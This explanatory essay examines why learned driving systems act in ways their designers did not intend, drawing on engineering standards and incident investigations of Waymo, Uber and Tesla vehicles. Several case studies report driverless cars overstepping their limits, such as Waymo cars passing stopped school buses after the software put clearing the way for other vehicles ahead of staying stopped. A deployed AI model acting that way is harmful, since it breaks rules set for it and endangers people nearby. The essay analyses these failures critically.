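# Why Learned Agents with Poorly Defined Scope Act in Unintended Ways: The Case of Self-Driving Cars

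## What counts as an unintended action by a learned driving system

A learned agent is a system that chooses its actions by a rule, called a policy, that engineers have fitted at least partly to data or rewards. The policy takes what the agent observes and returns an action. Game-playing programs, warehouse robots and self-driving cars can all be learned agents. Such an agent occasionally takes an unintended action, meaning one that its designers would reject if they saw the situation, whether or not it does any harm.

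An unintended action by a learned driving system can have different causes. The designers may never have settled the system's scope, meaning the conditions in which it should act and what it should do in them. In that case, more training won't make the missing decision for them. Or they may have settled the scope, but training produced a policy that doesn't keep to it. For example, if a detector misses children in raincoats, rewording the requirement won't fix it. The repair therefore depends on the cause, which a bystander can't identify by watching the car. Self-driving cars are a good place to study the difference because US regulators require companies to report crashes and file recalls, and federal investigators publish their findings.

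An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. SAE International, an engineers' association, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car controls its own steering and speed, but it has no ADS because a human must supervise throughout. At Level 3, the system drives, but a human must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no human to take over but works only in certain areas or conditions. A Level 5 system would work without that restriction. The areas and conditions a driving system is designed for, such as slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather, are its *operational design domain* (ODD). The ODD is only one part of the system's scope, because it specifies where and when the car may drive but not what the car should do there.

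The level of automation affects what observers can see. At Level 2, the human supervisor cuts many unintended actions short by braking, whereas at Level 4 they run to completion. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, similarly reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that driving with nobody in the car reveals situations that human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over".

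### From sensor readings to steering

In the textbook account, a driving system has three stages. Perception merges the readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and picks out the objects around the car. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. Planning selects a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point. A controller then converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

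Any of these stages can be learned or hand-written. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a design in which nearly all of them are learned. One neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, combines the sensor readings into objects and their properties. A second, trained on images and text together, interprets rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lanes beside it are clear, this network can signal that another route is better. A third component uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories for the car. The prediction stage can use methods taken directly from language models. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents MotionLM, a Waymo model that treats a trajectory as a sentence and small movements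 as its words, and forecasts traffic by continuing several sentences at once.

Early self-driving systems were modular. Engineers built separate models to find pedestrians, track cars and tell when a light had changed, then connected them. An end-to-end system instead uses a single network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking this approach. Waymo has also moved towards fewer and larger models, but it keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements between them and adds a separate layer that checks each proposed trajectory. Waymo says it does this because nobody can easily follow how a pure end-to-end network reaches a decision. Axios points out that Waymo has an interest in saying so, because a demanding safety standard favours the company with the longest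 record. Still, the argument has some force for crash investigators. If a modular car hits a cyclist, an engineer can look up whether the detector registered the cyclist, but an end-to-end network may not contain a separate detection to check.

### How training sets the policy

Training means adjusting the network's parameters until it scores well on some numerical measure. For a pedestrian detector, the measure is usually agreement with labelled pictures. For driving, there are two main training methods, and each uses a different substitute for what the designers want.

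Imitation learning trains a policy on recordings of people driving. The recordings consist of pairs of an observation *o* and the action *a* that the human took, and the policy gives that action a probability π(*a* | *o*). Training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all the recorded pairs. The sum has no separate term for safety, law or courtesy, so the policy learns these only to the extent that the drivers displayed them in the recorded situations.

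In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from rewards rather than by copying examples. It acts, generally in a simulator, and after each step *t* it receives a number, the reward *r*ₜ. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected value of the total, Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The designers express what they want as numbers in the reward. Suppose a reward gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts *C* points for a collision. The best policy under that reward will accept an extra collision risk *p* to gain *d* metres whenever *pC* is less than *d*. By choosing *C*, the designers therefore set how much collision risk the policy will accept for each metre gained, perhaps without noticing.

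Waymo uses both kinds of material. It once relied heavily on data from human driving, and it now has far more from its own driverless cars. It also runs reinforcement learning in simulation, using a learned evaluator called the Critic. The Critic also flags poor driving in the logs of real trips, and engineers generate better alternatives and train on them. The resulting models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to reproduce the behavior of the large "teacher" models, a procedure known as distillation. The cars therefore run a copy, probably a very good one, of the policy trained with rewards and recordings.

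### Where an intention can get lost

What designers want passes through several steps before it becomes a car's behaviour. Designers write some of what they want into a specification, as requirements, rules, costs or rewards. Engineers turn the specification into a training signal, which is the data and the reward. Training turns the signal into a policy, and the policy produces behaviour when it runs in a real car on a real street. For example, the wish that a car drive gently near schools has to pass through each of these steps.

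A written rule does not capture all of the intended behaviour. "Obey the posted limit in school zones" is easy to state and test, but it does not cover the next street at half past eight in the morning, when parents' cars are standing in a line. The designers may have a view about how the system should drive there but have left it out of the rule, or they may never have thought about that street. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), a paper on specifying the behaviour of driving systems, such gaps can arise because designers do not know what behaviour the environment requires.

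Even if a company writes down everything it wants the car to do, it must still express this in a form that training can use. For imitation learning, it needs recordings of people driving gently near schools, and people often do not drive that way. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) cites a survey-based estimate that US drivers break school bus stopping laws about 42 million times a year. The company can select careful drivers for its recordings, but someone has to know which habits to select for. For reinforcement learning, it needs a reward term for gentleness near schools and must specify how many seconds of delay that gentleness is worth.

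A good training signal can still produce the wrong policy. The recordings are finite, and more than one rule may fit all of them. If the children in the data always appear near school-zone signs, slowing down for the signs will look the same as slowing down for children. Distillation can add another error, since a student model may match its teacher on common scenes but not on rare ones. The road may also differ from the training data in its weather, layout or customs, which researchers call distribution shift. Finally, the cameras may be unable to see something the policy needs to take into account, such as what is behind a parked van.

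Waymo's checking layer is meant to apply the specification directly to the car's behaviour, without relying on the main policy's training. It tests every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop". However well engineered, the layer can enforce only what somebody put into it. It would presumably approve a legal speed on a street with no visible obstacle. Waymo also describes the layer as "AI-based", so the check itself still involves learning.

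### Two kinds of insufficiency in ISO 21448

Automotive engineers have terms for some unintended actions. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when something departs from its specified behaviour, as when a sensor breaks. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise even when the car works exactly as built. Its goal is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies".

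An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly an incomplete one, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation that contributes to such behaviour. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives two examples of performance insufficiencies, a front radar with too short a range and a steering system with a limited steering angle. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives an example closer to learning, an object detector that finds too few of the obstacles in front of it. Both kinds of insufficiency lead to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a triggering condition, which is a feature of the scenario that sets off the hazardous reaction, such as low sun behind a pedestrian.

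The wish about schools would go unmet because of insufficient specification if nobody wrote it down, and because of insufficient performance if the car could not recognise a child. A badly chosen reward is harder to classify. ISO allows for insufficient specification both in the whole vehicle and in its electronic parts, so the reward could count as a faulty specification of one part. It could also be that the vehicle's specification was sound and the trained network failed to meet it.

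The standard also sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Known harmless scenarios need no work, and known hazardous ones require a redesign or a restriction. Hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of are hard to deal with. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes the whole method as shrinking this last area until no unreasonable risk remains. Engineers can't count the scenarios they haven't thought of, so any claim to have finished rests on an estimate.

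*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that the key terms in ISO 21448 are circular. The standard explains hazardous behaviour through insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then defines each of those by its contribution to hazardous behaviour. *Risk Management Core* objects that the standard offers general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding insufficient specifications. This leaves the first step, turning what people want from the system into written requirements, with the least guidance.

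The standard's categories are also narrower than the notion of an unintended action, because they apply only when there is a hazard. A car that drives its passenger around the same block three times endangers no one, but its designers would still reject that behavior.

### The Santa Monica collision

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She reported minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, heading north. Five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth, went around its front, and crossed quickly between it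 and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front-right headlight, and stopped almost at once.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) adds that the system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's own model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the difference is large, because a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph. The NTSB's preliminary account confirms the initial 17 mph but gives no speed at impact, so the figure of under 6 mph comes from Waymo alone.

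An action by a learned driving system should count as unintended if its designers would not have wanted it, given what a competent observer could have known from the car's position just before it acted. Judging with hindsight would make every collision unintended, including the unavoidable ones. Judging by what the software detected would excuse actions caused by its perception errors. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* recounts cases in which Zoox test cars braked abruptly for road debris that did not exist. Braking was the right response to the debris the software detected, but no designer would want a car to do that on an empty road.

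By that standard, the braking in Santa Monica was surely what Waymo's designers wanted, but it is less clear that they wanted the car's approach speed. The collision took place in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, so 17 mph was well within the law. However, a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier, roughly two seconds' drive, and the NTSB does not give the car's speed inside that zone. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. (The NTSB, working from video, describes a queue where NHTSA describes a double-parked SUV.) A careful human who had just left the school gate might have driven more slowly than either limit required.

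The car's approach speed may have determined whether it hit the girl. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever its starting speed. On Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same spot, equally hard, would therefore have stopped short of the girl from any speed below √253, or about 15.9 mph. That includes 15 mph, which was the speed limit 40 feet earlier. This is a rough estimate, because the reported speeds are rounded and real braking is not perfectly steady, but it suggests that the important decision was the car's choice of 17 mph a few seconds before the emergency. Waymo's comparison with a human driver does not test that choice, because it places the human in the "same situation", which presumably includes the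 same approach speed.

So if there was a fault, it lay in the car's approach, and whether it was a fault depends on an expectation that may not have been in Waymo's specification. If the company had required extra caution near schools at drop-off time and the car did not show it, the requirement was lost at some stage after the specification was written. If nobody had considered the matter, the specification was insufficient. If the designers had considered it and judged 17 mph acceptable, the action was intended, and any dispute is between Waymo and the public over what a driverless car ought to do. The definition of an unintended action cannot settle that dispute, because it depends on what the designers wanted, which can itself be wrong.

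NHTSA has framed its investigation in similar terms. It is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and expects to examine the system's "intended behavior in school zones and neighboring areas". It has also asked Waymo how it maps school zones and how its cars detect children and groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the answers to these questions are blank, and the NTSB's account of March 2026 gives no probable cause, so outsiders cannot yet tell which of the three possibilities holds.

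### What a recall filing leaves out

The Santa Monica event is unusually well described, but no published document identifies a component that failed. Recall documents tend to be less detailed. In May 2026, NHTSA acknowledged a Waymo recall under the heading *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). A later NHTSA notice covers 3,871 vehicles whose software "may allow the vehicle to enter a closed freeway construction zone" and keep driving at speed.

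"Software" here could mean a learned detector that did not recognise cones, a hand-written rule with a missing case, an out-of-date map, or a reward that penalised stopping too heavily. The construction-zone notice promises an update that will detect such zones and avoid them, which suggests a gap in perception, but the wording would also fit a system that was never designed to detect them. Almost everything in Waymo's system is learned to some degree, but a crash or a recall is evidence of a training problem only when the company or an investigator has traced the behaviour to a learned component.

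## Defining where and when the car may drive

The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of a driving system's scope that engineers write down most formally. Developers give it to regulators, test teams and city councils, who can compare it with real streets. The ODD is therefore a good test of how much of a system's scope people can define in advance.

### How engineers write an ODD

The main standard for defining where and when a car may drive is ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (ISO, 2023). It sorts driving conditions into three families of attributes: scenery elements, which do not move; environmental conditions, which cover weather, light and data connections; and dynamic elements, which are the other road users and the car itself. Its British forerunner, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), set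 out nearly the same families and included the ODD of a real trial, which the Capri project ran off the public roads in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) has since replaced that text with guidance on applying the ISO standard. The table lists the ISO attributes beside some of the trial's entries.

| Family | Attributes in ISO 34503 | Entries for the Capri trial |
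|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Zones; drivable area (type, geometry, lanes, signs, edges, surface); junctions; basic, special and temporary structures | Shared space only; no ice; no flooding; standing water in small depths only |
| Environmental conditions | Air temperature, wind, rain and snow; particulates; illumination; connectivity | Wind up to 15 m/s; rain up to 10 mm/h; light or moderate snow; day or night |
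| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents; the car itself | Vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorized agents |

In the text version of the trial's ODD, one entry reads "For rainfall, we allow [up to 10 mm/h]". A short entry can commit a developer to a lot, because under Khastgir's rules, naming a broad category includes everything within it. His definition of vulnerable road users, for example, includes people on horseback.

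Suppose there are *n* attributes, and attribute *i* can take any value in a set *V*ᵢ. One full set of conditions is then a list of values (*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ), and the operational domain is the set of all such lists. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines an ODD as a subset of that domain, specified by a collection of statements about the attributes. A checklist with one line per attribute can describe only subsets of the form *A*₁ × … × *A*ₙ, where the values permitted for one attribute don't depend on the values of the others. Real limits often don't fit that form. One of Khastgir's samples allows motorways, but not in the rain, and this needs an extra sentence because it restricts a combination of two attributes.

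A program can check an ODD for some errors. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) presents an ISO 34503 template written in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. In the sample entry, the region is Sweden, the lane is 2.8 metres wide and traffic keeps to the right. The template rejects any lane width outside the range from 2.7 to 3.2 metres, and it has no default for the side of the road, so whoever writes the ODD has to choose one. ASAM (2025), an association that standardizes automation software, has released OpenODD, a format for exchanging such files between companies. These tools can detect contradictions and blanks, but not an attribute that was left out of the template.

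An ODD also needs a rule for conditions it does not mention. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the two modes that OpenODD offers. In restrictive mode, anything unspecified lies outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it lies inside. Skoglund and colleagues write their ODD in restrictive mode. A real street nearly always contains something unlisted, such as a kite caught on a lamp post, so although a restrictive ODD is complete on paper, a car that followed it to the letter would hardly ever drive. A permissive ODD is too broad instead, and commits the developer to conditions that nobody has thought about.

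### Why no ODD is complete

ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the *target operational domain*, the set of real conditions where the system has to work. The standard therefore calls for an objective ODD boundary and a fallback manoeuvre when the car leaves it, which assumes that the car can detect that it has left. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) goes further and treats the target domain as impossible to specify.

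One reason is that the road is an open world, where new things keep appearing. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters. Nobody foresaw them, many datasets lack them, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the rider as a pedestrian. If a car has a restrictive ODD written before scooters arrived, encountering one takes it outside its domain. But the detector labels the rider as a pedestrian, which the ODD allows, so the car keeps driving. *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) makes the same point about rare and difficult situations in general, many of which would by definition be missing from the ODD's description.

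A description also has to stop at some level of detail. Even for rainfall, which is easy to measure, Khastgir asks developers to state the period and the area over which they average it. A limit of 10 mm/h averaged over an hour would permit ten minutes at 60 mm/h, which is "violent rain" on Khastgir's scale, followed by fifty dry minutes. Even at the same intensity, two showers may affect a car differently if one has larger drops. Abrecht and colleagues note that a planner needs to know an intersection's lanes, signals and traffic, while a camera-based detector is also sensitive to light, colour and texture. At the level of pixels the possibilities are practically infinite, so the ODD can only be a coarse description of the part of the world that matters.

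A more detailed ODD might not help if the detail is of the wrong kind. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid (2024) argue that a learned model has its own operating domain, which differs from the one people wrote for it. An ordinary component's written temperature limits match its real ones, and a thermometer can show whether the component is within them. A neural network receives arrays of numbers, and the inputs that make it fail may not correspond to anything a person would think to list. Conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as fog and rain, do not necessarily make it fail. In Ryan and McDermid's example, an object detector labelled a photograph of street art on a building as a bus. Khastgir's taxonomy includes buildings, painted or not, so a street with a mural would fall inside any ordinary urban ODD.

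One misread photograph doesn't show how often this happens in cars, which can also measure distance with lidar and follow an object from one frame to the next. But Ryan and McDermid's argument depends only on it being possible. They worry that a team that ignores this possibility while refining its written ODD and testing against it may close a few gaps and gain false confidence about the rest. They would rather examine the trained model to find out where it actually works, then add safeguards for the gaps that matter. They are unsure whether this is feasible. Someone would have to translate the model's internal features into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining can change where the model works.

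### What an incomplete ODD is still good for

Abrecht and colleagues accept that nobody can specify an ODD in full, but they still use it to set the strategy for collecting data. If the ODD includes night, rain and roundabouts, the developer sends cars out to record all of these, and the recordings also capture murals, wet leaves and odd hats that nobody listed. This is a reason to record on real roads, since somebody chose almost everything that appears on a test track or in a synthetic image. Hawkins gives safety engineers similar advice in *Defining the operating environment*. He writes that nobody publishing a taxonomy would claim it is complete, and that a very detailed one becomes unmanageable. He suggests starting coarsely and adding detail where experience shows that it affects the vehicle, for instance where a camera turns out to be sensitive to low sun.

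So an ODD need only be complete enough to guide data collection and testing. That seems right for those purposes, because a missing attribute may show up in next month's recordings and the team can then add it. It is less adequate for people who treat the ODD as a promise. A regulator who hears that a car is safe within its ODD will take this to cover the street with the mural. Hawkins himself warns that if the ODD omits an important condition, the safety work may never address it. The condition may well be in the data, but without a label nobody can count how often it occurs or score the system on it separately.

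### Covering every pair of conditions

Even the conditions on the list have too many combinations to test them all. A small ODD with 12 attributes, such as road type, rain and lighting, and four possible values for each attribute has 4¹² = 16,777,216 combinations of one value per attribute. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values, such as heavy rain with darkness. There are 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs of attributes, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 1,056 pairs of values to cover.

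Covering those pairs takes few tests, because each test contains 66 of them. If the tester picks values at random, a test has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any given pair. After *N* such tests, the expected number of missing pairs is 1,056 × (15/16)ᴺ, which drops below 1 at *N* = 108. Some set of 108 tests must therefore cover every pair, and a tester who chooses the values carefully needs fewer.

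Those 108 tests cover about one in 155,000 of the possible combinations. Whether this matters depends on how many conditions must coincide for the car to fail. If two are enough, at least one test includes them, but if it takes four, the tests probably miss them. There are 495 ways to choose four attributes and 4⁴ = 256 sets of values for each choice, which makes 126,720 sets of four values. Each test contains 495 of these, so 108 tests contain at most 53,460, and at least 57.8% are never tested.

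The raw totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, since many combinations are impossible (heavy snow at 35°C) and most of the others are presumably harmless. But the totals are also based on only 12 attributes, far fewer than ISO 34503 provides. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) cites earlier work that found a persistent gap between the number of scenarios needed for statistical purposes and the number that can be computed. It describes combinatorial coverage as a tractable proxy, which is fair as long as covering 100% of pairs isn't taken to mean covering 100% of the ODD.

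### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car with a human supervisor inside struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. There was no crosswalk at that spot. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the results of the federal investigation.

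The radar detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, Fortune (2019) reported from the investigators' findings. The software then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, according to Streetsblog USA (2019). With 1.2 seconds left, it identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, but by then it was too late to brake safely, according to WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019).

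Marquette University Law School's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunctions May Not Be So Complicated After All* (2020) explains why several seconds of warning helped so little. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from what objects of that type usually do. It assigned pedestrians in a crosswalk the goal of crossing the street, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians elsewhere in the road, so it could only extrapolate their paths from their past positions. Each time the system changed the pedestrian's label, it lost information about her trajectory, which made extrapolation harder. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

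None of the conditions was unusual. Khastgir's taxonomy includes both vulnerable road users and pedestrian crossings, so a pairwise test plan would cover the pair "pedestrian present, no crossing". But a test with someone standing on the pavement would be enough to cover it. ODD attributes describe what is on and around the road, and ISO leaves the movements of other road users to the scenarios that testers build on top of the ODD. Uber's engineers could therefore have completed such a plan without ever testing how the car responded to a person crossing the street in front of it.

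Uber could not have solved the problem by narrowing its ODD either. Although a company can choose which roads its cars use, it cannot control where people cross them, and an ODD that excluded pedestrians outside crosswalks would exclude nearly every city street. The gap was in the designers' expectations about people. Ryan and McDermid cite the crash as a case of a learned component that does not understand its domain. That explanation fits the wavering labels, but the missing goal seems more like a design decision, in which case more training data for the classifier would not have supplied it. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers* reports that Uber made extensive changes to the system after the crash.

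### Tesla's Autopilot

A developer can also set a sensible limit but fail to make the car obey it. Under Khastgir's specification, an automated driving system should monitor the attributes of its operational design domain (ODD). If these are about to worsen, the system may hand over to a human, switch to a reduced mode or bring itself to a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable stop. For driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, Khastgir advises that drivers should not be able to switch the feature on outside its ODD.

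The owner's manual for Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, said the steering function was meant for limited-access highways, but the car let drivers use it on other roads. In May 2016, a driver using Autopilot died near Williston, Florida, when his car hit a truck crossing the highway. Autopilot was not built to handle cross traffic, which limited-access highways don't have. In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and other carmakers add safeguards that restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. After a similar fatal crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, Tesla maintained that limits on the operational design domain (ODD) don't apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where it is suitable.

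Tesla's argument has some merit, since the driver remains responsible for the driving at Level 2. But it relies on the driver to know and respect a limit that the car does not appear to have. Limits on road type are also among the easiest to enforce, because a car can identify the road it is on from a map and a satellite fix, without having to assess rain or the depth of a puddle.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million US cars under NHTSA recall 23V838. According to the recall documents, the steering function's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added further checks on drivers, including when they used the function away from controlled-access highways, but it did not disable the function there. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of cars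 that had received it and noting that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Eight years after the Williston crash, the limit on road type still depended largely on the driver.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to get through, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. Four days later, Waymo's safety board decided to recall 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems.

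In this case, the car went wrong in how it responded to the water. The usual arguments about incompleteness do not explain the failure, since Khastgir's taxonomy already had separate entries for flooded roadways and standing water in 2020, and the Capri trial excluded floods outright. The car's perception also seems to have worked, at least well enough to recognize a possible danger.

An ODD does not normally settle such things. Shinde and colleagues, who work for the driverless-truck company Torc Robotics, propose filling this gap with "behavioral competencies". Each competency specifies an action, the conditions for it and a measure of success, such as changing lanes in the rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. A competency for floods might apply to roads with speed limits up to a stated value and require the car to stop before any water whose depth it can't determine. Their illustrative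 list of 21 behaviours has no entry for floods.

Waymo may have had such a requirement. The recall report gives no cause, and its wording fits several. The designers may never have decided how much doubt about the depth should make a car stop, or they may have decided but the software underestimated the depth. The defect appears "on higher speed roadways", where a sudden stop risks a collision from behind, so the system may have balanced that risk against the danger of the water and slowed down instead of stopping.

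On the day of the incident, Waymo began an interim remedy that narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with an elevated risk of meeting a flood on a faster road. Transport Topics' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* quotes a statement in which the company described this as limiting access to higher-speed roads where flash flooding might occur. The boundary used to depend on the water in front of the car. It now also depends on the forecast and the place, which Waymo can check before the car sets out. The drawback is that cars stay off many roads that turn out to be dry. Waymo later took a similar step in its construction-zone recall, for which NHTSA records an interim restriction on freeway driving.

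Waymo could also enforce its new limit in a way that Tesla did not, because it owns every affected vehicle. It applied the change to all of them on April 20, with no owner to opt in or out. But the restriction only makes the cars less likely to encounter deep water. In its May 11 letter, NHTSA said the final remedy was still in development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Until that remedy is in place, a car that meets deep water on a fast road nobody expected to flood will presumably do what the car in San Antonio did.

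## Aims that conflict when no one has ranked them

A driving system can stay inside its ODD and still act wrongly because two of its designers' aims call for different actions. Both aims may be sound. For example, a car should not hold up a bus or a fire engine, and it should stay where it is while children cross the road to a school bus. If the designers never decided which aim takes priority when a car cannot meet both, the car's scope is underspecified, meaning it leaves open something the right action depends on. A more detailed list of permitted roads and weather would not help, because it would not rank the aims.

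Waymo's cars ran into this problem with school buses in 2025, and federal investigators were still working on the case in November 2026.

### The August 2025 release

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus when its stop arm is out and its lights are flashing, and wait until it moves again (NewsNation, *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*). Other states have similar laws. On September 22, 2025, an Atlanta school bus was letting students off when a Waymo car approached its right side from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its entire left side, passing close to the students and then the extended stop arm. Waymo said in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* that the lights and stop sign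 were not visible from the car's angle of approach, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children.

In a December filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed a group of incidents to how its cars decided when to move, rather than to a perception problem such as a hidden stop sign. The company had already designed its cars to avoid impeding "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses, when it issued a new driverless release dated August 20, 2025. The release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to get out of the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

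According to Waymo, the release left both aims unchanged and changed only the prediction that determined whether one of them applied. The company doesn't describe the new predictions, but the two aims could conflict because a bus at a stop will soon drive off, and a car stopped in front of it would then be in its way.

The first event that Waymo traced to this cause was also on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. This may have been the Atlanta car, although NHTSA says that one stopped first. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, after such events had become more frequent, and the company installed a fix in all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On November 24, Topka asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an email from NHTSA's defects office, whether Waymo planned a recall. The company decided to conduct one on December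 2.

Waymo told NHTSA that the updated software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The company thus described its repair as a ranking of the two aims, but did not say how the software had chosen between them before. The old version may have weighed one against the other or followed a rule that put moving out of the way first.

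Waymo also reported that the behaviour had caused no collisions and that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. The behaviour was still unintended. According to Good Morning America, Vishay Nihalani, a product director at Waymo, told ABC News that "just operating safely isn't enough".

### Violations after the fix

All Austin school district buses have had cameras since 2016 that record any vehicle that passes illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a November 20 letter from the district's lawyers, reports 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began in August, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was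 still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. It was more willing to restrict its service in 2026, when it limited freeway driving after its cars entered construction zones (NHTSA, 2026).

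The fix did not reach every car until November 17, so those five violations don't prove that it failed. A video from December 1 is stronger evidence that it did. The district's police chief told Fox Business that the bus in the video had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before a Waymo car passed it (*US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*). In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test. A district official told School Transportation News that "another two or three violations" followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

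On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin met an oncoming school bus on a road with two lanes in each direction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The bus had its red lights on and both stop arms out, and the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, through which people elsewhere give a driverless car information or advice without steering it. While the car waited, four other vehicles drove past the bus. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus, followed by one more vehicle.

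The conflict described in the recall does not seem to explain this event. The car had stopped and stayed there until a person gave it false information about the signals. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or said whether that person had a poor view, made a careless mistake or was overloaded with requests.

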